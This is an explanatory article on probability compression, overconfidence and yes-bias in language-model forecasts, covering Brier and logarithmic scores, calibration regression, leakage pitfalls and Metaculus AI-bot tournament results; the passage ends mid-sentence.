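# Favourite-longshot bias and probability compression in language model forecasts

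## Forecasts as probabilities, and three ways they can be wrong

Probability compression is a forecasting fault in which the stated chances lie nearer 50% than events justify. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to something that happens three times in a hundred, and 85% to a near-certainty. Some researchers report compression in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when people ask them for the probability of a future event. Others have tested similar models and report the opposite. Compression resembles the favourite-longshot bias, which economists have studied at racetracks since 1949. It is hard to tell whether a particular model's probabilities are compressed, partly because other faults can produce the same score.

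### How a language model produces a forecast

The task begins with a yes-or-no question and a deadline. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gathers such questions every night. Some come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A program generates the rest from public datasets, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. After the deadline, the program checks the outcome and records a 1 for yes or a 0 for no.

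The simplest method is to give the model only the question and ask for a number. The model must then rely on what it learned in training, which often ended months before the question was written. Most serious systems therefore also supply news articles. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a typical small pipeline. A language model writes five search queries, and a retrieval program uses the queries and the question to find the twenty closest articles. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6 and summarises the more relevant ones in bullet points. It then reasons in writing towards a probability. It forecasts five times, and the system reports the median.

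*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system from the investment firm Bridgewater. It runs ten copies of the model on each question, and each copy chooses its next search based on the results of its previous one. A supervisor model then reads the reasoning from all ten, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the plain average of the ten forecasts only when it reports high confidence in the change. Finally, a formula pushes the result away from 50%. Anyone testing such a system for compression has to know whether the forecasts were recorded before or after that last step.

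Runs are repeated because the models' outputs are partly random. *The Corroboration Illusion* ran one small model twice on the same questions, and the model's forecasts moved by 6 percentage points on average. Larger models can be steadier. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which studied whether models can predict which late-stage cancer trials will be completed, found that repeated runs typically differed by about 2 points.

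Here, a model's forecast is the probability it writes in its answer. This is different from the probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in its text. For example, a model can assign nearly 100% probability to "70" as the next token while forecasting a 70% chance.

### Log odds and two ways of scoring

Percentage points are a poor measure of the difference between forecasts near 0% and 100%. A rise of two points barely changes a 50% chance but triples a 1% chance. Forecasters avoid this problem by using log odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1−p)). A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, so its log odds are ln 3, or 1.10. A 25% chance has log odds of −1.10, and a 50% chance has log odds of zero. Log odds have no upper or lower limit. The gap between 3% (−3.48) and 10% (−2.20) in log odds is about the same as the gap between 50% and 78%.

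Most studies grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 64 live market questions, where it scored 0.100 with news search and 0.361 without it. Without news search, it therefore did worse than always answering 50%.

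The Brier score has the useful property of rewarding honesty. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event occurs and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better, and always saying 50% scores −0.69. A forecaster who gave 0% to what happened scores minus infinity. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, a DeepSeek model answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the cancer trials. The researchers asked the model about some trials six times, and for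 about a fifth of these its answers jumped between 0 and 100, so at least one answer to each of those scored minus infinity.

The choice of score matters a lot for long shots. Under the Brier score, forecasting 10% for an event with a 3% chance adds an expected penalty of 0.0049, the same as forecasting 57% for an event with a 50% chance. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is 0.037 for the long-shot error and 0.010 for the other. Compression at the bottom of the scale will barely affect the results of a benchmark that reports only Brier scores.

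### Three faults

Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 30% of the events a forecaster puts at 30% happen. Forecasts can be miscalibrated because the probabilities are too close to 50% (compression, or underconfidence) or too far from it (overconfidence). They can also be too high overall (yes-bias) or too low. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher probabilities to events that will happen than to events that won't, whatever their exact values.

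An invented example shows how these errors differ. Five forecasters each answer the same 200 questions. The events happen 20% of the time in one half of the questions and 80% of the time in the other half.

| Forecaster | Says, for the 20% half | Says, for the 80% half | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Compressed | 35% | 65% | 0.18 | −0.55 |
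| Overconfident | 5% | 95% | 0.18 | −0.64 |
| Yes-biased | 38% | 91% | 0.18 | −0.57 |
| No discrimination | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The compressed, overconfident and yes-biased forecasters have the same Brier score to two decimal places, although each needs a different correction and the first two need opposite ones. Readers therefore cannot tell from a published Brier score alone whether a forecaster's probabilities are compressed.

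*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives an example of probabilities that are too high overall. A model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis, then tried to solve them. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would have scored. Its ranking of the problems was still informative: it solved 5% of those with estimates in the 50s and three of the eight with estimates in the 80s. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and this model reached 0.71. Predicting one's own proofs is a different task from predicting the news, but this error takes the same form in both.

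That study describes its model as overconfident, meaning that its probabilities were too high. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 as underconfident, meaning that the probabilities they gave to biological hypotheses were too low. Neither term, as used here, refers to distance from 50%, so a paper that calls a model "underconfident" is not necessarily evidence of compression.

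A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred of those forecasts comes true, but the forecasts don't distinguish one cardinal from another. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This observer looks miscalibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did. Yet the observer has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the flat 1% (lower is better), and the better logarithmic score, −0.032 against −0.056 (higher is better).

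The flat 1% is an example of forecasting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event in question. If the base rate is b, this forecast has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is very low for rare events: 0.0475 if they happen 5% of the time. So 0.25 is a sensible reference only when yes and no are about equally common, and on most question sets a model should beat the base rate before anyone credits it with insight. The margin can be small. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them any news. On events after their training cutoffs, the models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216.

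Poor discrimination is also the only one of the three faults that a formula cannot correct. A formula can move forecasts away from 50% or lower them all, but this leaves their order unchanged, so better ranking requires better evidence or better reasoning. Igoe and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which adjusts the log odds by a slope and an intercept. It brought the models' calibration close to that of a model the team had trained for the purpose, but did not change the ranking.

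### The racetrack pattern

The favourite-longshot bias is the tendency of betting prices to overvalue unlikely outcomes and undervalue likely ones, so bettors lose more per dollar on outsiders than on favourites. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) puts the losses in American horse races at about 61% for horses at 100/1 or longer and 5.5% for favourites.

Read as probabilities, such prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Compressed forecasts err in the same directions, but the cause may differ. Gamblers might enjoy a risky bet, a motive with no obvious counterpart in a model asked to write down a number. Snowberg and Wolfers found that misjudged probabilities explain the prices of combination bets better than a taste for risk does, which makes the two cases somewhat more alike. But even among human bettors, the bias is less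 uniform than its reputation suggests. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that long shots on Polymarket lose or make money depending on how one groups related contracts.

### Too cautious or too bold?

Alur and colleagues hold that language models hedge by moving their forecasts towards 50%. In their example, a model gives a forecast of 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, and found all five overconfident. Even with the best calibrated of them, Claude Opus 4.5, events given a probability above 90% happened only 70% of the time. Alur and colleagues suspect that hedging comes from training on human judgements of the model's answers, which they think probably teaches caution.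 Nel suspects the same training causes overconfidence and suggests it may reward sounding sure.

These findings suggest that a user should adjust low forecasts in opposite directions, though they do not strictly contradict each other, since the models and questions differed and only the Bridgewater system could search for news. The Bridgewater correction multiplies log odds by √3, which turns a 5% forecast into 0.6%. In Nel's data, the forecasts that Claude Opus 4.5 put below 10% averaged 5%, but 19% of those events happened, which is about thirty times the Bridgewater figure. The 19% is rough because it comes from only 7 events out of 36.

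How much compression matters depends on how the forecasts are used. It doesn't affect an inspector who only needs to know which ten suppliers to visit first, because it preserves their order. But it can mislead anyone who multiplies the probability by a sum of money. Suppose a company has 100 sites, each with a 3% chance of an accident costing $1 million, and could remove the risk at any site for $50,000. The expected loss per site is $30,000, so the protection is not worth buying. If the model's forecast is 10%, the expected loss appears to be $100,000, and the company spends $5 million to avert $3 million of expected damage. The error in percentage points grows when risks are combined. With ten independent risks of 3% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 26%, but a planner using 10% for each would calculate 65%.

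Overconfidence leads to the opposite mistake. If the true chance is 10% and the model's forecast is 3%, the same company saves its $5 million but can expect to lose $10 million in accidents. The user is unlikely to notice the error from the number alone, because 3% looks just as precise when it should have been 10%. Li and colleagues warn that people tend to trust calibrated-looking figures more than their reliability warrants.

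## How to measure compression apart from discrimination

A few hundred resolved forecasts are often enough to reveal compression, but a single forecast isn't, because an event given a 10% chance may or may not happen. The analyst collects the forecasts, draws a calibration curve, fits a slope and an intercept to the log odds, and puts intervals around both. Finally, the analyst assesses discrimination with a separate measure.

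### Collecting forecasts and drawing the curve

Each forecast's record should include the stated probability of Yes, the outcome, the date and a label for the question. Questions that depend on the same event, such as an election, also need a shared label. The analyst should save the probability as the model wrote it, before any averaging or correction, since either can change the slope.

To draw a calibration curve, the analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability, then plots each group's average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of its events that happened on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. Compressed forecasts form a steeper line, below the diagonal for unlikely events and above it for likely ones. Overconfidence makes the line flatter than the diagonal, and pure yes-bias puts it below the diagonal throughout.

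*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) warns that the curve's appearance depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts. Small samples make this worse. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 events that happened and 200 that did not, and considers it defensible to report only the slope and intercept for smaller sets. Only about 120 of Nel's 300 Kalshi questions resolved Yes, so the set falls short of that minimum.

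### The slope and the intercept

The regression is

logit P(event) = a + b·logit(p),

where p is the stated probability. A statistics program finds the a and b that would have given the corrected forecasts the best total logarithmic score. In terms of odds, the equation raises the stated odds to the power b and multiplies the result by eᵃ. With a slope of 2 and an intercept of zero, stated odds of 4 to 1 correspond to real odds of 16 to 1. The intercept is the log odds of events that the forecaster puts at exactly 50%, because logit(0.5) is zero. If a is −1.1, those events happen 25% of the time.

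Suppose a model has made 400 forecasts, 100 at each of four levels.

| Stated probability | Events that happened, out of 100 | Log odds of the forecast | Log odds of the observed frequency | Forecast after doubling its log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | −1.39 | −2.75 | 5.9% |
| 40% | 31 | −0.41 | −0.80 | 30.8% |
| 60% | 69 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 69.2% |
| 80% | 94 | 1.39 | 2.75 | 94.1% |

In every row, the observed log odds are about twice the stated ones. The regression gives a slope of 1.98 and an intercept of zero, so the forecasts are compressed but have no bias toward yes. Doubling the stated log odds lowers the Brier score from 0.149 to 0.135 and leaves discrimination unchanged.

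Both coefficients need confidence intervals. If the 400 questions are independent, the 95% interval for the slope is about 1.6 to 2.3, which excludes 1. But if the model had answered only 100 questions, four times each, and given the same forecast every time, the data would carry no more information than 100 forecasts, and the correct interval would be about 1.2 to 2.7.

A clustered bootstrap accounts for the dependence between forecasts on the same question. The analyst draws questions at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many questions as the original, and includes all of a question's forecasts each time it is drawn. The analyst refits the regression on each of a thousand or more such samples and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the slopes. If several questions depend on one event, the analyst should draw whole events instead.

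In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) fitted this regression to prediction market prices, treating each trade as a forecast. Standard errors that allowed for correlation between trades on the same event were around 50 times as large as those that assumed independent trades. In political markets on Kalshi, the slope was 0.53 higher for large trades than for single-contract trades. The interval for that gap was 0.29 to 0.75 when Le resampled trades, and 0.12 to 1.80 when Le resampled events. A forecasting benchmark has far fewer repeated forecasts per event than a market has trades, so the correction will also increase its standard errors, but by less.

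The slope should always appear with the intercept, because a forecaster with pure yes-bias has a slope of exactly 1 even though its probabilities are too high on every question. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 medical papers that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer whose forecasts were too low. Its slope was 0.93 on 894 new patients, so the spread of its probabilities was about right, but 23% more of the tumours were malignant than it had predicted.

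A slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 do not guarantee good calibration either. Forecasts could be too extreme at low probabilities and not extreme enough at high ones, and a straight-line fit would average the two errors. Le therefore checked the regression against a method that assumes only that events with higher prices happen more often. At a price of 75 cents, which should correspond to a 75% chance, the method's estimate of the real frequency was 89% in political markets and 69% in weather markets. This agrees with the regression slopes, which also indicated that prices were too close to 50% in political markets and too far from it in weather markets.

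### Cautious forecasts can be correct

A forecaster with little information should stay near 50%, so the regression is needed to tell whether forecasts near 50% are compressed. If a forecaster only ever says 40% or 60%, and the events happen at exactly those rates, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a slope of 1 and a Brier score of 0.240. Multiplying their log odds by √3, as the Bridgewater system does, turns 60% into 67% and 40% into 33%, and worsens the score to 0.245.

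Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, found the same contrast in ice hockey. They compared the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for 868 games, which ranged from 26% to 77%, with random numbers generated over the same range. The best-fitting slope was 1.40 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.07 for the random numbers. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts therefore needed widening, while the random numbers needed shrinking almost to a constant, even though both sets covered the same range.

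Even the 1.40 is weak evidence of compression. Guthrie and Franck also tested whether the FiveThirtyEight forecasts needed correction at all. Starting from even odds, they found a 99% probability that the forecasts needed none. A season of 868 games was too short to establish miscalibration of that size, partly because forecasts near 50% provide little information about the slope.

A forecast of p from a calibrated forecaster adds p(1 − p)·logit(p)² to the precision of the estimated slope (one over its squared standard error). A forecast of 10% adds 0.43 and a forecast of 40% adds 0.04, so one forecast of 10% adds as much precision as about eleven of 40%. A hundred forecasts split evenly between 40% and 60% leave the slope uncertain by about ±1, which is too much uncertainty to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one who should double their log odds.

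### One point cannot identify the fault

Sometimes the only published evidence is a single point on the calibration curve. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, reported that when a team of AI bots in its 2024 tournament forecast 29%, the event happened 12% of the time. The forecasts were too high, but either compression or yes-bias would produce this error.

In log odds, the bots' forecast was −0.90 and the observed frequency was −1.99. A slope of 2.2 with no intercept maps the first number to the second, as does a slope of 1 with an intercept of −1.1, or any slope b and intercept a that satisfy a = −1.99 + 0.90b. These corrections agree for a forecast of 29% but differ elsewhere. A forecast of 75% becomes 92% if the error is all compression, and 50% if it is all yes-bias. To distinguish compression from yes-bias, the analyst needs forecasts well spread along the scale, preferably on both sides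 of 50%.

A question set on which most answers are No creates a milder version of the same problem. Most of the forecasts will be below 50%, where compression pushes them up, so the average forecast will be too high. Suppose the compressed model from the table forecasts 20% on 900 questions and 80% on 100, and the events happen at the same 6% and 94% rates. Its forecasts average 26%, but about 15% of the events happen. Someone comparing only those two averages would mistake the compression for yes-bias.

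The regression gets this right if it estimates both coefficients together, giving a slope of 1.98 and an intercept of zero. But the term "calibration intercept", common in medical statistics, refers to the intercept estimated with the slope fixed at 1, as Van Calster and colleagues define it in their 2024 guide. On these 1,000 forecasts, this intercept is −0.87. Using it as a correction would lower the 80% forecasts to 63%, when 94% of those events happen. A paper that reports an intercept should state whether the slope was estimated or fixed at 1.

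### Measuring discrimination

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the safest measure of discrimination because it uses only the order of the forecasts. In the 400-forecast example, pairing each of the 200 events that happened with each of the 200 that did not gives 40,000 pairs. The event that happened had the higher forecast in 32,397 pairs, and the forecasts were tied in 5,406, which each count as half, so the AUROC is 0.88. Doubling the log odds or dividing every probability by 100 would not change it.

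Metaculus used a more intuitive measure, the average forecast on questions that resolved Yes minus the average on questions that resolved No. The gap was 21 percentage points for the bots and 36 for professional forecasters, and Metaculus concluded that the bots were worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. But the gap also depends on calibration, as Van Calster and colleagues note of the same measure in medicine. In the 400-forecast example, the correction widens the gap from 30 points to 46 without changing discrimination. Compression alone could therefore explain a difference as large as the one between the bots and the professionals. The bots may well have been worse at discrimination, but an AUROC would have been better evidence.

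AUROC depends on the mix of questions. If a set combines events with roughly even odds and near-impossible ones, a forecaster can score well just by recognising the near-impossible ones. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only when the models answer the same questions.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination in a way that an analyst can undo. Put the N forecasts into groups, where group k has n_k forecasts, an average forecast of p_k and an observed frequency of o_k. Let o be the overall frequency of Yes. Then

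Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term, reliability, penalizes miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. The second, resolution, measures how much the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency, and a higher value is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the questions. The equation is exact when all forecasts within a group are the same and approximate otherwise.

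Here is the 400-forecast example before and after the correction.

| Measure | As stated | After doubling the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| Reliability | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| Resolution | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.115 | 0.002 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average forecast on Yes minus average on No | 30 points | 46 points |

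All of the improvement comes from reliability. A correction of this kind can remove only the reliability term, so the size of that term is the upper limit on the improvement. For this model the limit is 0.014.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the split to compare agents with a prediction market. If the market is calibrated, an agent's lead over it is roughly the agent's resolution minus the market's, minus the agent's reliability penalty. An agent can therefore sort events better than the market and still score worse. On the same questions, a calibrated market with a resolution of 0.108 would score 0.142, which beats the uncorrected model above but not the corrected one.

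In Le's market data, political contracts on Kalshi had by far the worst reliability of six subject areas, at 0.024, while the other five were at or near zero. They also had the best Brier score, 0.119 against 0.156 to 0.185 elsewhere, because their resolution was high. Ranking the six areas by Brier score would therefore put the most compressed prices first, which is right as a measure of overall accuracy but doesn't show the compression.

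The uncertainty term explains why Brier scores from different question sets are hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster has perfect foresight about the rare events but knows nothing about the rest, and scores 0.125 overall. Another knows nothing about the rare events but scores 0.15 on the 50% questions, where forecasting the base rate would score 0.25, and gets 0.099 overall. The second forecaster has the better score, even though the first one's foresight about rare events is remarkable.

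Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the commonest calibration figure in papers on language models. It is the average distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency, weighted by group size:

ECE = (1/N) Σ n_k |p_k − o_k|.

The ECE and the reliability term don't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because the ECE takes the absolute value of each gap and the reliability term squares it. In the example, the gaps are 14, 9, 9 and 14 points, so the ECE is 0.115. Suppose a second model's forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% come true 34%, 49%, 51% and 66% of the time. Its gaps are the same size, so its ECE and reliability term are also the same. But its slope is about 0.45, which means it is overconfident, and doubling its log odds would make its forecasts worse.

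Keeping the sign of each gap gives a poor measure of compression, because positive and negative gaps cancel. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a signed error that averages the observed frequency minus the stated probability. The gaps in the first model are −14, −9, +9 and +14 points, which add up to zero. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a low signed error may reflect this kind of cancellation, and advises reporting the signed error beside the ECE.

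*V-ECE* (2026) improves on this by adding up errors towards 50% and errors away from 50% separately. It would count the first model's whole 0.115 as underconfidence. But yes-bias can still distort the result. If a forecaster says 29% and the frequency is 12%, the method counts the error as underconfidence whatever its cause, so on a set of mostly unlikely events, pure yes-bias would look like compression.

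A constant base-rate forecast also has an ECE near zero, so *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) adds the Brier skill score, which is the proportion by which a forecaster improves on the base rate's Brier score. The 400-forecast model has a skill score of 40% before correction and 46% after. In Nel's test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6% and the other four models scored below zero.

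### Traps in the data

All of these calculations assume that the model did not know the outcomes. The cleanest test uses questions that are still open, but the analyst must then wait for them to resolve, so many researchers use past events instead. Paleka and colleagues document several ways in which the answers to past questions leak to the model.

Sometimes knowing that a question has already resolved is enough to infer its answer. A 2021 question asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, which she would have reached in 2026. If a 2025 test includes that question as already resolved, the answer must be No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial once one knew they had resolved by the test date. Search engines can also leak answers. A search for the Japanese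 group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to dates before October 2024, returned a page about the Nobel Peace Prize it won that October. Stated training cutoffs are not exact either. A GPT-4o model with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a November 2023 meeting when the prompt gave its cutoff as November, although Paleka and colleagues allow that it may have guessed.

Leakage inflates discrimination. It can also create false compression, when leaked information about an outcome moves a forecast only part of the way towards it. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 70% to 80 questions without leakage, and 56 come true. It also assigns 70% to another 20 questions where some information has leaked, and all 20 come true. The frequency is now 76 out of 100. If the same happens at 30%, so that only 24 out of 100 come true, the slope is about 1.4, and an analyst who corrected for it would make the model's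 forecasts worse on questions without leakage. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the test date. They also treat a model's release date as a safer limit on its knowledge than its stated cutoff.

A model with search can also find other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues raise this as a problem for claims that models match human accuracy, since a model can copy the market. Copying also matters for calibration, because Le found political prices compressed towards 50% at most horizons. A model that copied those prices would appear to hedge when the compression came from the market.

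Correlated questions can distort measured calibration as well as widen its confidence interval. In 2024, a forecaster could have assumed that one candidate would win the American presidential election and answered every question about 2025 accordingly. Paleka and colleagues note that this strategy is much more likely to top a benchmark than honest probabilities are. If the assumed candidate wins, the forecasts look accurate and perhaps even too cautious. If not, they look wildly overconfident. Bootstrapping over the questions cannot correct for this, because they all resolved under the same election result. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different starting dates.

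Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because their errors are correlated. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of their six models on the same events had an average correlation of 0.62 after the training cutoffs. Six models with slopes above 1 on one question set are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent findings. To compare two models, they take the difference in score on each shared question and bootstrap those differences, which removes the luck common to both.

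The tails of the scale usually contain too few events. In the 400-forecast example, 6 events out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. If a model forecasts 3% on 50 questions and none of the events happen, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. An analyst needs about 330 forecasts at a true rate of 3% to expect ten events. A single surprise can also move the slope. If the 400-forecast model made one more forecast, at 0.1%, and the event happened, its slope would fall from 1.98 to about 1.8.

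Forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, so the regression cannot use them unchanged. Analysts usually clip them, replacing 0% with something like 1%. If a model answers only 0% or 100% and is right 95% of the time in both cases, clipping to 5% and 95% gives a slope of 1.0, clipping to 1% and 99% gives 0.64, and clipping to 0.1% and 99.9% gives 0.43. The same forecasts can therefore appear calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on the clipping limit. A report should give the limit and the number of forecasts it affected, and repeat the regression with another limit. Le avoided the problem by leaving out prices below 5 cents and above 95, which is reasonable but means that the slopes cannot be used to judge a 1% forecast.

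Wrongly recorded outcomes cause a similar problem for forecasts near 0% and 100%. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated system that resolves questions by searching the web. If 3% of outcomes are wrong, events with a true chance of 1% will be recorded as happening about 4% of the time, and a forecaster who correctly gives them a 1% chance will look overconfident. Paleka and colleagues show that keeping forecasts away from 0% and 100% can improve the logarithmic score when outcomes contain such errors.

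The last mistake is to treat confidence in the chosen answer as the probability of Yes. If a model answers No and is 80% confident, its probability of Yes is 20%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy, which suits quiz questions. With forecasts, that measure can't detect yes-bias, because it treats a confident No and a confident Yes alike. It also varies with difficulty, as the same study found models underconfident on easy question sets and more overconfident as tasks got harder.

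Nel's study appears to have mixed up confidence that the answer is Yes with confidence in the model's own answer. Its prompt asked for a Yes or No answer and then for confidence that the answer is Yes. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% on only one of the 300 questions. If these numbers were all confidence in Yes, it expected Yes on nearly every question and would have been right about 40% of the time, because 40% resolved Yes. Its answers were right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered No and then given its confidence in No. The study's calibration table nevertheless compares these numbers with how often the answer was Yes. In the group above 90%, average confidence was 96% and 34% of questions resolved Yes, a gap of 62 points. Compared with the accuracy of its own answers, GPT-5.2's confidence was still too high overall, but by 15 points, averaging 80% against 65% accuracy.

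Claude Opus 4.5 seems mostly to have followed the instruction, since 177 of its 300 numbers were below 50%. Fitting the regression to its ten published groups gives a slope of about 0.5, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 if the questions are independent, and an intercept of about −0.3. Its overconfidence in that test therefore doesn't depend on the mix-up. It is worth taking a minute to compare the share of forecasts below 50% with the share of No answers before fitting anything.

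## What live tournaments against professional forecasters show

A live tournament avoids most of the leakage that spoils tests on past events, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. Since July 2024, Metaculus has run such tournaments for AI bots, which are programs that gather news about a question and prompt one or more language models for a probability. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answer some of the same questions. The results are good evidence of the bots' accuracy but weaker evidence of their calibration, because several of the reports compare only accuracy.

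Each season's main result compares a team of bots with the team of professionals. A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is normally the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). If it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave to No. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

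### The third quarter of 2024

The first tournament had over 300 yes-or-no questions. Each stayed open for 24 hours, and only a bot's last forecast counted (Metaculus, 2024). *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reports that 55 bots entered and that Metaculus chose the best nine for a team, based only on questions that the professionals had not answered. On 113 questions that both teams answered, the bot team scored −11.3, with a 95% interval from −21.8 to −0.7.

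The bots also stayed nearer 50% than the professionals, who were willing to forecast below 2% and above 90%. The professionals' calibration was reasonable. Their lowest fifth of forecasts averaged 2%, and none of those events happened. Their highest fifth averaged 83%, and 72% of those events happened. The bots' calibration curve was below the diagonal, which Metaculus interpreted as a "positive bias", or yes-bias. Metaculus gave the example of events the bots forecast at 29%, which happened 12% of the time.

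That example depends on very few events. If each point on the curve represents a fifth of the questions, it covers about 23 forecasts, and 12% of 23 is about three events. Three out of 23 is consistent with a true rate from 3% to 34%, so this point alone doesn't show that the forecasts were too high. The position of the whole curve is better evidence.

In its report on the following season, Metaculus described the same bots differently, as having "appeared to be underconfident". Its earlier suggestion of lowering the bots' 30% forecasts to 20% fits either description, since either a slope of 1.64 or an intercept of −0.54 would produce that change. These corrections have opposite effects on the five questions where the bots did worst relative to the professionals. The bots had forecast between 70% and 75% on all five, the professionals had been much lower, and none of the events happened.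 The slope correction would raise a 72% forecast to 82% and reduce the bots' score by another 47 points on each question. The intercept correction would lower the forecast to 60% and increase the score by 36 points.

These five misses suggest yes-bias or poor discrimination more than compression, since events that a compressed forecaster puts at 70% happen more than 70% of the time. But they are weak evidence, because even events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 72% fail to happen 28% of the time, and these questions were listed only because the forecasts did badly on them.

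The bots' five best results fit a pattern of caution. On each of those questions, the professionals had forecast probabilities above 89% or below 11% and been wrong. A team that stays nearer 50% than its opponent will lose slightly on most questions and occasionally win by a lot. For example, if the bots say 10% and the professionals say 3%, the bots lose 7 points when the event doesn't happen and gain 120 when it does. This pattern shows that the bots were more cautious than the professionals, but that may be because they knew less.

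The bots also seem worse at discrimination. Their average forecast was 21 points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 36 points for the professionals, but compression could explain the smaller gap. On linked questions about cryptocurrency values, the bots' probabilities added up to more than they should, which could result from either yes-bias or compression. The bots may well have had all three faults (weak discrimination, compression and yes-bias), but the published figures are not enough to separate them.

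### A well-calibrated bot in the fourth quarter

The next season allows a cleaner comparison because the bot team had only one member. That bot was so far ahead of the others that Metaculus's selection method selected no other bots for the team. Software engineer Phil Godzin built it using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bot scored −8.9 against the professionals on 96 questions, with an interval from −18.8 to 1.0.

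Both the bot and the professionals appeared well calibrated. The bot's lowest fifth of forecasts averaged 7% and its highest fifth 76%, while the professionals' averaged 2% and 87%. The bot's forecasts therefore stayed closer to 50% than the professionals' did, without being noticeably compressed. Multiplying the bot's log odds by √3, as the Bridgewater system does, would turn 7% and 76% into 1% and 88%, close to the professionals' averages. But it would also make a calibrated bot overconfident.

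The bot also showed little sign of yes-bias. Its forecasts averaged 50% on questions that resolved Yes and 24% on those that resolved No. About twice as many questions resolved No as Yes, so its overall average was about 33%, close to the share that resolved Yes.

When a forecaster is calibrated, the gap between those two averages becomes a fair measure of discrimination. It then equals

variance of the forecasts / b(1 − b),

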